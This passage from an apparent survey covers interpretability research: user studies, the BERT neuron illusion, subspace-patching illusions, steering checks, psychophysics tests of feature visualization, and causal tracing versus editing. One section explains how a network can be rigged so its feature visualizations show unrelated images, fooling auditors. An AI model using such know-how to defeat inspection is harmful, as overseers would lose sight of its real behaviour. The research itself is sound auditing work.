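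Professionals as well as crowd workers had trouble with such material. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted examples of those problems in a dataset and a model. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists each explored the model with one of two popular tools and answered questions about it.

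| Planted problem | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might no longer apply | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions gave little basis for improving the model | 8 |
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of some high earners | 4 |
| Two inputs recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |

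The high score for old data is weak evidence about the tools, because the researchers asked participants directly whether the model would work on current data. The age problem was a better test. Replacing the ages made the model's predictions jump at 38, and one of the tools could plot this jump exactly. Six participants used that tool, which displays a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The other five used SHAP, a program that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

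Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Across their studies, few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious. They did so even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though this was less common among more experienced participants.

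The eleven-person study shows that experts' satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence for it, even when the explanation is accurate. This matters for the many visualization papers that relied on experts' opinions or case studies. The study can't show that people would have found more problems without a tool, because everyone in it had one.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

What dataset examples suggest about a neuron can depend on the dataset, even though they seem safer than saliency maps because they are real inputs that activate the neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in Google's language model BERT, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. All seven authors, including PAIR's founders, Viégas and Wattenberg, worked at Google Research.

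They fed the model sentences from several collections and looked for those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each list alone would have suggested a clear meaning, but the three meanings have nothing obvious in common.

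To see how common this was, the researchers examined 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions. For each, they looked at the ten most strongly activating sentences from one of four collections. As a control, they used 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random or the most strongly activating.

Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. So the patterns were usually real, but they weren't evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit, because random directions produced them about as often. On average, the annotated neurons showed 2.5 different patterns across the collections.

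The researchers attributed this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar activations to sentences on similar subjects, so the most extreme sentences in any direction are often close neighbours that share a subject. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so the same direction leads to different neighbours in each. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns. One annotator found about one pattern for every two directions, and another found three for every two.

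For about 2% of the pairs of neurons and words tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. That is far more pairs than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that researchers should check their interpretations on several datasets, not that directions are meaningless.

Their finding is a problem for both communities. Summit, for example, shows ten dataset examples for each channel. Someone who thinks neuron 221 detects questions about songs might predict its activation quite well on other Quora questions, so a user study with inputs from the same collection could confirm the mistake. Circuits researchers also used dataset examples, but those who studied curve detectors drew their own curves as well, which partly protects against this problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied only whole-sentence activations,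 mostly in one layer of one language model, and left open whether the illusion occurs in image networks.

### A picture of a donut for a neuron that detects feathers

Feature visualization doesn't depend on a collection of inputs in this way, but it can fail for another reason. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can reveal how a neuron responds to artificial images when the neuron responds differently to photographs.

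They first built networks in which this was certain to happen. In InceptionV1, they took one neuron that responds to feathers, F, and one that responds to donuts, D. They trained a classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization, including the random noise at the start. They then added three neurons, which work in simplified form like this:

B = max(0, D − k × E)

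C = max(0, F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large number, say 1,000. For a photograph of feathers, F might be 8 and D might be 2. E is 1, so B is max(0, 2 − 1,000), or zero, while C is 8. A's activation is therefore 8, the same as the feather neuron's. During feature visualization, E is 0, which sets C to zero, so A copies the donut neuron. The optimization then produces a donut, although A ignores donuts in photographs.

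With the same method, Geirhos and colleagues shuffled the visualizations of the entire last layer and made neurons' visualizations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also fooled feature visualization without a classifier, in a different network. Visualizations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so they added neurons that stay inactive until the activation exceeds anything seen in photographs. All 512 channels in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy didn't change.

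These networks show that a neuron's visualization can be unrelated to its normal behaviour, but not that this happens in networks nobody has tampered with. The risk of being misled is greatest for an auditor inspecting a model built by a company with something to hide.

For ordinary networks, the researchers devised a separate check. They made feature visualizations for the classes in the last layer of an unaltered InceptionV1 and ran them through the network. If the cat visualization shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. In each layer, they measured how closely the two patterns of activation agreed and put the result on a scale:

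score = (visualization and same class − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

Each term is an average similarity. "Same class" compares two photographs of, say, cats, and "different classes" compares a cat with an aeroplane. A score of 1 means that the visualization resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does. A score of 0 means that it is no closer than a photograph of something else. The score stayed around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

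Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but the check supports only a weaker claim. They tested visualizations of whole classes, while circuits researchers relied mostly on visualizations of neurons in earlier layers, such as the curve detectors. The score also compares all the activations in a layer at once, so a visualization that correctly shows a cat's ears and fur may score low because it leaves out the typical background of cat photographs. Still, low scores in layers that supposedly detect parts of objects are hard to dismiss as differences in fine texture.

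Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well anyone can predict a neuron's activations from the two images that make its activation highest and lowest. If the activation is known to range from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. No other way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error for every neural network, because networks with the same extremes can respond quite differently to other images. This is a worst case, and trained networks might be much more predictable. Measuring how well people predict activations from such images requires experiments.

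They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. They warn that even this combination may be unreliable, since others have found ways to manipulate dataset examples too.

### How a patch can activate a dormant pathway

Feature visualization changes only the input, but experiments that change activations directly can also mislead. Researchers who think that features are directions often want to replace only the part of a component's activation that lies along one direction, instead of patching the whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can create an effect that the component doesn't normally have.

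Take two sentences, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Let a and b be a component's activations for these sentences, and v the direction of interest, with length 1. The researcher measures how far each activation extends along v and adds the difference to b:

patched activation = b + (a·v − b·v) × v

If the model then answers "Paris", v does not necessarily carry the landmark's location. It may be a mixture of two directions, neither of which carries the location. The value along one direction differs between the sentences, but that direction is disconnected, meaning that later weights cancel it out and it cannot affect the answer. The other direction is dormant, meaning that it could change the answer but has the same value for both sentences, so it normally plays no part in determining which answer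 the model gives.

In an invented example, the disconnected direction is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, and the dormant direction is 0 for both. Other parts of the model supply the right answers. The researcher patches along the diagonal between the two directions, v = (0.71, 0.71):

1. The Eiffel Tower activation, (1, 0), extends 0.71 along v, and the Colosseum activation, (−1, 0), extends −0.71.
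2. The difference is about 1.41. Multiplying it by v gives (1, 1).
3. Adding this to the Colosseum activation gives (0, 1).

The dormant direction was 0 in both sentences but is now 1, and if it is strong enough, the model answers "Paris". This change came entirely from a difference between the sentences along the disconnected direction. Replacing the component's whole activation would give (1, 0), so the dormant direction would stay at 0 and the model would still answer "Rome".

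Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task in which "John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". They searched automatically for directions along which a patch changes the output. The search found one that seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in a layer that contributes little to the task, according to Wang and colleagues' earlier map of the circuit. Makelov and colleagues argued that similar directions probably exist in many layers between two communicating components. They also found one when the model recalled facts, which may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact the model recalls even if the model doesn't store it there.

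They considered another interpretation, in which the component does hold two signals that usually cancel out, and the patch separates them. They thought it implausible that so many layers would contain such perfectly balanced pairs. They did not reject the method as a whole, and used the same search to find a direction elsewhere in the model that does encode the names' positions. They confirmed this with further experiments on how the model uses that direction.

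In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the definition of an illusion. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a researcher who applied it would reject good explanations, including some that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. Although Geiger had helped develop the search method that Makelov and colleagues criticized, he and his coauthors credited the examples with moving the field forward.

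The arithmetic follows from the definition of a patch, so the objection doesn't affect it. Researchers still disagree about how often such cases arise in careful work, and whether splitting a direction into disconnected and dormant parts is enough to discredit it. Either way, the patch alone doesn't show whether the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes. That takes further evidence, such as where the direction gets its information and which later components read it.

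### Steering as confirmation of a label

Researchers face a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which can extract millions of features from a language model. That is too many for people to label, so another language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. The description is therefore based on what activates the feature, not on how it affects the output. To check the description, researchers often use steering: they set the feature to a chosen strength and see whether the output changes to match. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model had recommended walking, but with the feature set this high it recommended walking across the bridge.

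In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (January 2026) tested how well this approach holds up in Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, using autoencoders that others had already trained. They reproduced the basic results, extracting features and steering the model with them. But whether steering worked depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Some features activated in unexpected places, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

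A successful steering demonstration shows that a feature can push the output towards a topic in at least one setting. It doesn't show that the label describes what the feature does at its normal strength or in other contexts. Researchers who try several strengths and report only the one that works make the same mistake as those who report only the most favourable measure from a user study. A stricter test would fix the label, strength and prompts in advance and count how often steering has the predicted effect.

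Ronge and colleagues, who described their work as an initial stress test, concluded that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses, and suggested concentrating on predicting and controlling what models write. They had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's internals, so they assumed that similar features form in different models. Their results weaken the general claim that such features give dependable control, but some of the problems may come from the particular autoencoders they used. The study also can't show that Anthropic mislabelled the features it found in its own model.

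## Whether people can predict a network from mechanistic explanations

Circuits researchers use feature visualizations and dataset examples as evidence of what a neuron does. If these pictures show what it does, other people should be able to use them to predict how the neuron will respond to a new photograph. The proof by Geirhos and colleagues concerns the worst possible network, so it doesn't show how well people can do this with an ordinary trained one.

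Between 2020 and 2024, four studies tested whether people can predict a network from mechanistic explanations, with more than 2,000 participants. Their method came from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception by having people make many simple choices. Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel, two researchers in Tübingen, worked on all four, so the studies build closely on each other but are not independent checks.

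### Feature visualizations against photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the images that Olah and colleagues' 2017 method produces. They used the same software and the same trained copy of InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN), and asked Olah for clarifications over Distill's Slack channel.

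Each trial was about one channel. The participant saw two photographs in the middle of the screen and had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. The other produced a low activation. Nine reference images on one side showed what activates the channel most, and nine on the other showed what activates it least. The reference images were either feature visualizations or photographs, and control trials had none. Participants had as much time as they wanted and learned the right answer after every trial.

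In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels. The researchers drew 36 of these at random from across the network and picked the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with feature visualizations and 92 ± 2% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. The margins are two standard errors, or roughly 95% confidence intervals. Without reference images, participants scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster than with feature visualizations, and were more often very confident.

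Some of the correct answers were luck. Suppose that a participant recognizes the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, getting half of those right:

score = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × score − 1

On this simple model, people recognized the answer in 64% of trials with feature visualizations and 84% with photographs.

A second experiment compared ten experts with 13 lay people on 80 channels. It also varied how many reference images they saw.

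| Experiment and display | Feature visualizations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First, nine images of each extreme | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, nine images of each extreme | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, one strongly activating image | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Borowski and colleagues describe the second row as a replication of the first. The advantage of photographs did replicate, and it grew. But the score for feature visualizations fell by ten points with the same display, so the 82% comes from one set of channels and ten people, and a typical score may well be lower.

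Experts did not do significantly better than lay people (p = 0.44), though with groups this small, the study could have missed a modest difference. The task also gave experts little chance to use their knowledge, because participants saw no weights and were not told which layer a channel belonged to. Lay participants could do the task with just the instruction to find a computer program's "favorite images".

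The study also addressed the common suspicion that researchers publish only the feature visualizations that make sense. Participants did slightly better on the nine hand-picked channels than on the random ones, but the difference was not significant. They disagreed widely about how intuitive the images were, and a few found them exhausting. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

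Photographs may have done better partly because the reference and test photographs came from the same collection. If a channel responds to dogs and most of its top photographs show dogs on grass, people can use the grass to find the right answer even if it doesn't affect the channel. Olah and colleagues had recommended feature visualization to separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. Borowski and colleagues replied that the point of explaining a network is to understand how it behaves on natural images. This is a good reply if the goal is to predict the network's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether feature visualization makes that separation.

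Feature visualizations also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the optimization once the activations matched, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Reviewers and audiences also asked the team about causes, which led to a second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). The team reasoned that someone who knows which part of an image activates a channel should be able to predict what happens when that part disappears.

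The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and covered part of it with a plain square. A computer tried every position for the square and kept the versions with the highest and lowest activation. Participants saw both versions and the original, and had to choose the version that activated the channel more. If the channel detects dogs' heads, they should choose the version with the head still visible. Looking for grass no longer helps, because covering the grass would barely change the activation.

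The main results come from 250 crowd workers, split into five groups of 50. The first group saw nine feature visualizations as reference images, and the second saw nine photographs. The third saw five photographs and four feature visualizations, and the fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The fifth saw no reference images.

People were right in 67 ± 4% of trials with feature visualizations, and in between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds of reference image. Without reference images, they still scored 60 ± 3%, presumably because some patches look more important than others whatever the channel detects. Always choosing the version in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63%. The reference images therefore improved accuracy by only about seven points over no images and four over this rule.

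Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, and two researchers who had designed the task did only one to six points better than the crowd workers. People did well on one channel that seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black, but on most channels they were close to chance or just above it.

The photographs' advantage from the first study had disappeared. This would be expected if the advantage had come from clues such as the grass, but a harder task can also bring all the scores closer together and hide a real difference. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that feature visualizations are especially good at showing people what causes an activation.

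All the squares in the task were the same size, which probably lowered the scores, because a square might cover only part of the relevant feature, or several features at once. For some photographs, even the best and worst positions produced fairly similar activations. People tended to do better when the difference was large, so some of their errors were on photographs where the two positions were nearly tied.

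### One picture among several kinds of evidence

Since 2017, Olah and colleagues had recommended combining feature visualizations with dataset examples, so a circuits researcher can object to testing the visualizations alone. With this practice in mind, Zimmermann and colleagues included a group whose reference images mixed the two. That group did no better than the others, so adding photographs to the feature visualizations is not enough by itself.

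The objection is stronger when applied to the rest of what circuits researchers do. The researchers who studied curve detectors used drawn images and weights and worked for months, while participants in the occlusion experiment typically spent between four and nine seconds on a trial. A fairer test would give people the researchers' final description, such as "curves in this orientation", and ask them to predict the neuron's response to new images. Cammarata came close to this when he sorted image patches blind, but he was one of the researchers.

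However, Cammarata and colleagues thought a glance at such pictures was usually enough to tell what a family of neurons does, and the experiments tested something close to that. If, as this defence holds, the pictures only suggest hypotheses that months of work must then confirm, people who use Summit or the Activation Atlas also get only hypotheses from the pictures, which are most of what they see.

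Another possible reply is that a random sample of channels includes many that no circuits researcher claims to understand. Olah estimated that these were the majority in InceptionV1. A polysemantic neuron should be hard to predict, and people's failure to predict it would confirm what *Zoom In* reported. The comparison with hand-picked channels is relevant to this reply but too small to settle it. A larger comparison could use neurons that circuits researchers had said in advance were well understood.

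### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Networks newer than InceptionV1 might be easier to understand. They make decisions more like people's, so perhaps they use features that people recognize. Larger networks also have room to give each feature its own neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested these ideas on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using the task from 2020.

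The smallest network was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about a million photographs from ImageNet, others on 400 million images from the LAION collection. The researchers randomly chose 84 channels or neurons from each network and had 30 crowd workers judge each one. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed quality checks.

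With photographs as reference images, people scored around 80% on every network. Most of the differences between networks were not significant, and people found none of the newer networks easier to predict than InceptionV1. People did slightly worse on the most recent designs. Photographs again helped more than feature visualizations. Feature visualizations helped considerably more on a network trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it, but still less than photographs did.

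The 80% score was measured with test photographs from the very ends of each channel's range. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme photographs. In the version closest to the original, the strongly activating photograph still activated the channel more than about 99% of all photographs did. In that version, scores dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were feature visualizations. Performance declined further as the test photographs became less extreme. Channels that people had found easy in the original task did not reliably hold up best.

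This result is the strongest evidence against inferring a channel's normal behaviour from the images that activate it most. The researchers considered whether the task was unfair, since a channel might respond to one thing when strongly active and to another when moderately active. They found that the distribution of activations fell smoothly, with no separate peaks, and concluded that the channel was probably doing the same thing throughout. That inference is weak, because a channel that responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars could easily produce a smooth curve if the two ranges of activation overlap.

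Circuits researchers can also point out that the task measures a different quantity from the one they study. The experiments averaged a channel's activation over the whole photograph, so a photograph with one small, perfect curve could rank below one with faint curved texture everywhere. Cammarata and colleagues looked at individual patches instead, and considered weak activations less important than strong ones. On this view, the harder task tests people on responses that the explanation never covered. If so, "this neuron detects curves" is a claim about the neuron's strongest responses, and researchers who make it need to say how strong a response must be for the claim to apply.

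Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that their approach assumes features correspond to individual units. Circuits researchers had doubted this since at least 2020, when *Zoom In* defined features as directions. People scored well above chance in the original task, so individual units are not meaningless. But the results can't show how well people would predict a direction chosen because it seemed to carry a single feature.

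### Clearer images and sparse features

Researchers have responded to such findings by trying to improve either the pictures or the units that the pictures describe. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to improve the pictures. Standard feature visualizations maximize an activation, and in modern networks they tend to be full of repeated patterns, which can drive the activation far higher than any photograph would. VITAL instead takes photographs that strongly activate a neuron, records the distribution of activations they produce in several layers, and adjusts a new image until its distribution is similar. For neurons inside the network, it also weights each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the chosen neuron. This is meant to leave out, for instance, the grass behind a bird when the neuron responds to the beak.

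Görgün and colleagues report, based partly on a user study, that their images were more understandable than those from earlier methods. The images do look more like recognizable objects. But something can appear in them just because it was common in the reference photographs, which weakens the causal link that circuits researchers had claimed for feature visualization. Whether the method removes irrelevant things depends on how well it estimates relevance. To test whether the images help people predict a network, researchers would need to compare them with the reference photographs, the baseline that earlier feature visualizations failed to beat.

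In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and built circuits from the resulting features rather than from neurons or attention heads. For each feature, human raters saw the words that activated it most, passages with the activations highlighted, and the words whose probability changed most when the researchers removed the feature. The raters wrote a description of the feature and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100.

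| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest estimated effect on matching verbs to subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest estimated effect on guessing professions from biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Sparse features scored higher than neurons in every row, by 20 points for the random ones and by more than 45 in the biography task. The biography score of 81.5 is an average for the 30 most influential features in that task, which were probably easier to interpret than most because many features in the biography circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, which a reader can spot at once. The random features' score of 52.8 is a better guide to sparse features in general.

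Unlike the percentages in the image experiments, these scores record raters' opinions about whether a feature made sense. Nobody tested whether the raters could predict when it would activate. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a feature by its subject, for example "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern such as plural nouns. A rater who made this mistake could still give the feature a high score. If the researchers had asked raters where the feature would be active in new passages, a passage about politics with no plural nouns would have exposed the error.

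Although the paper calls the raters crowdworkers, they came from the Slack channel of ARENA, a community of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. The researchers acknowledged that this had influenced the results and expected ratings from a random group to vary more. Specialists are a sensible choice for rating features that specialists will use, but people interested in the method may also judge it generously. Comparing features with neurons helps correct for raters who score everything generously, but it helps less with raters who already believe sparse features are better and can recognize them by their tidier highlighting.

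### A program in place of the participants

Testing people is expensive. The 2023 study covered 767 units in nine networks and estimated that judging every unit in InceptionV1 alone would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced a program that performs the same task.

The program uses DreamSim, a network that other researchers had trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. For each of the two test photographs, it calculates how much more the photograph resembles the strongly activating reference images than the weakly activating ones:

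preference = average similarity to strong references − average similarity to weak references

It converts the two preferences into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (preference of the right photograph − preference of the wrong one)))

Here α is a constant that determines how sharply p changes with the difference between the two photographs' preferences. The researchers set it using 5% of the units that people had judged. In an invented example, the right photograph has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, so its preference is 0.20. The wrong photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40, so its preference is −0.05. The difference is 0.25, and if α is 10, p is about 0.92. The average of p over 20 such pairs is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

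Zimmermann and colleagues compared this score with people's results from the 2023 study. The correlation across individual units was 0.80, close to the maximum they could have expected of about 0.82, since each human score came from only about 30 answers and was therefore noisy. The correlation across network averages was 0.98.

They also made predictions in advance, which is a stricter test. They used the program to find the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in InceptionV1 and one other network, leaving out units that people had already judged. The 236 people they recruited did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units, as predicted. The correlation for the new units was 0.85. The program is a good substitute for crowd workers for this task and these kinds of networks.

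The program only compares how images look, without looking for a feature, and its only information about the network is which images activate a unit. Yet its scores follow people's almost as closely as the noise allows. Visual similarity is therefore enough to account for most of the differences in scores between units, although this doesn't prove that people use the same strategy. People may score highly on a unit because the images at each extreme resemble one another, without having worked out what the unit detects.

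Zimmermann and colleagues' measurements of a network during training support this reading. The score was already above chance before training began, when the weights were still random. The units appeared to depend heavily on colour, so the images that activated each unit most looked alike. A good score therefore does not guarantee that the explanation reveals something the network has learned. The saliency maps that stayed the same for a random network had the same limitation. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined while accuracy improved. The researchers suggested that the network first learns simple features such as colours and later replaces some of them with complex ones that are harder to recognize. They hope it will become possible to train networks to maximize the score, but doing so could encourage simple features at the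 expense of useful ones.

The program let the researchers examine more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. InceptionV1, the network on which circuits researchers did most of their early work, scored highest. Their success in naming its neurons may therefore overstate how well the same approach would work on other networks.

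They also ran a small comparison of an image network's original units with features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic difference. This seems to conflict with the ratings that Marks and colleagues collected, but those were opinions about features in a text network, while this comparison measured how well the most extreme images match. A sparse autoencoder could also make moderate activations easier to understand without changing how similar the extreme images look.

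In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues proposed a different kind of automation for language models, in which one model writes a description of what a unit in another model does. Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, two of the researchers who had studied curve detectors, were co-authors. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, later work questioned whether the descriptions were correct. The image score involves no descriptions, so it avoids this problem but can't be used to learn what a unit detects.

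## Whether interpretability tools help people do a task

People usually use interpretability tools to correct a model's mistake, find out whether it is biased, or decide whether it is safe to release, and few use them to predict how strongly a neuron will respond to a photograph. Visualization researchers would ask whether a tool helps people do those practical tasks better. A circuits researcher could answer that an accurate account of a network is worth having before anyone finds a use for it. Since 2023, several teams have tested whether accurate accounts are also useful, though not all of their tests involved people.

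### Finding a fact and changing it

If researchers know where a language model stores a fact, they should know where to change it. Meng and colleagues introduced both causal tracing and an editing method called ROME, which changes weights in one layer so that the model gives a new answer. They chose the layer using tracing results averaged over many facts. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in that layer.

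Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. Their co-author Been Kim had also co-written the 2017 argument for testing explanations with people. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing layer by layer. They also edited the fact at different layers, for example to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden, and scored the edit by how far the probability of the new answer rose:

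edit score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

If the probability of "Sweden" rises from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95. If tracing shows where to edit, scores should be highest at the layers with the strongest tracing results.

The researchers found no such pattern. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, so facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to edit. It was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

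One reason might be that ROME nearly always works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much unexplained, yet tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an editing problem that nobody needs to solve in practice, which the researchers designed to imitate tracing by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway.

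The tracing results may still be right. Suppose ten people pass a message down a line. An observer might correctly report that the fourth person has it at noon, but anyone further along could still replace it. Hase and colleagues suggested that something similar happens in a language model, where an edit to one layer can override information that builds up in others. Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathways are another possible explanation. In either case, tracing shows which activations carry the fact when the model recalls it, but someone editing the model needs to know which weights to change to produce a different answer.

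Hase and colleagues said their findings did not invalidate the tracing results. Tracing had drawn attention to the last word of the subject, and ROME does work better on average when it edits the representation of that word. So tracing gave editors a useful hint about which word to choose, but not which layer to choose for a particular fact.

The findings do weaken a common argument in circuits research. Researchers often edit the component they have identified and treat the resulting change in behaviour as evidence that they found the right one. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence for that conclusion. Researchers would also have to show that the same edit fails, or works less well, elsewhere.

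Under the definition that Sharkey and colleagues adopted, a mechanism can count as understood without helping anyone do a task, because being able to predict the network's behaviour is enough. A map that doesn't help in choosing a layer to edit might still support good predictions about something else. But if an account of a mechanism supported no predictions beyond the experiment that established it, and helped with no task, it would not count as understanding, however careful the experiment. Hase and colleagues tested only two models on short factual sentences, so their results don't show how often confirmed mechanisms are of so little practical help.

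### A dashboard tested on the network and on people

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests one system, TalkTuner, with both a user study and experiments on the network. Wattenberg and Viégas, the founders of PAIR, supervised the work at Harvard. TalkTuner adds a panel beside a chatbot to show what the model has apparently inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can change these values and have the chatbot answer again.

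The researchers first needed to find the inferences inside the model, an open-weight chatbot called LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a known attribute, such as being an adolescent. On these they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … )

The x's are activations, the θ's are weights learned from the conversations, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. One set of probes, for reading, used the activations after the researchers added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. A second set, for control, used the activations at the end of the user's last message.

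An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the user, but the model might not use that information. Chen and colleagues therefore pushed the activations in ten layers along a probe's direction and checked whether the answers changed. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, for instance once with the activations pushed towards "male" and once towards "female". They then used another language model, GPT-4, to identify which answer was which.

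| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Successful interventions, reading probe | Successful interventions, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

GPT-4 would have been right about half the time by guessing, so the directions clearly affected the answers. In all four cases, the probes that were better at reading an attribute were worse at changing it. With 30 questions, each difference amounts to only a few answers, but the pattern resembles Hase and colleagues' finding that the best place to read something from a model may not be the best place to change it.

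The researchers then had 19 people use the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. Each person used three versions: the plain chatbot, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls. After six exchanges, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Averaged over whole conversations, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

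These percentages measure whether the panel was right about the user, but the panel is supposed to show what the model has inferred, which may be wrong. The chatbot recommended dresses to one man while the panel listed him as female. The panel was wrong about him but correctly explained the chatbot's behaviour. For a tool like this, faithfulness to the model matters more than accuracy about the user, and the 30-question tests are better evidence of faithfulness than the 78% figure.

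Participants liked the panel, with average ratings on a seven-point scale of 6.1 for wanting to see the model's inferences and 6.0 for wanting to use the controls. Nearly half noticed biased answers. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status towards "low". The researchers had not anticipated this kind of bias and took it as a sign that studying users is valuable.

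The user study is weaker evidence than the interventions. Chen and colleagues recorded mainly ratings and interview comments. They did not measure whether participants made better plans with the panel, or how many biases participants would have found by typing "I don't have much money" into the plain chatbot. The Maldives trip was a single answer, so someone would have to repeat the change with many requests to know whether the model regularly shortens poorer people's holidays. All participants had used chatbots before, and most were students or researchers. The researchers presented the system as a design probe, a working prototype for collecting reactions and ideas, and ratings and comments are reasonable evidence for that purpose.

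### Correcting an answer without finding the fault

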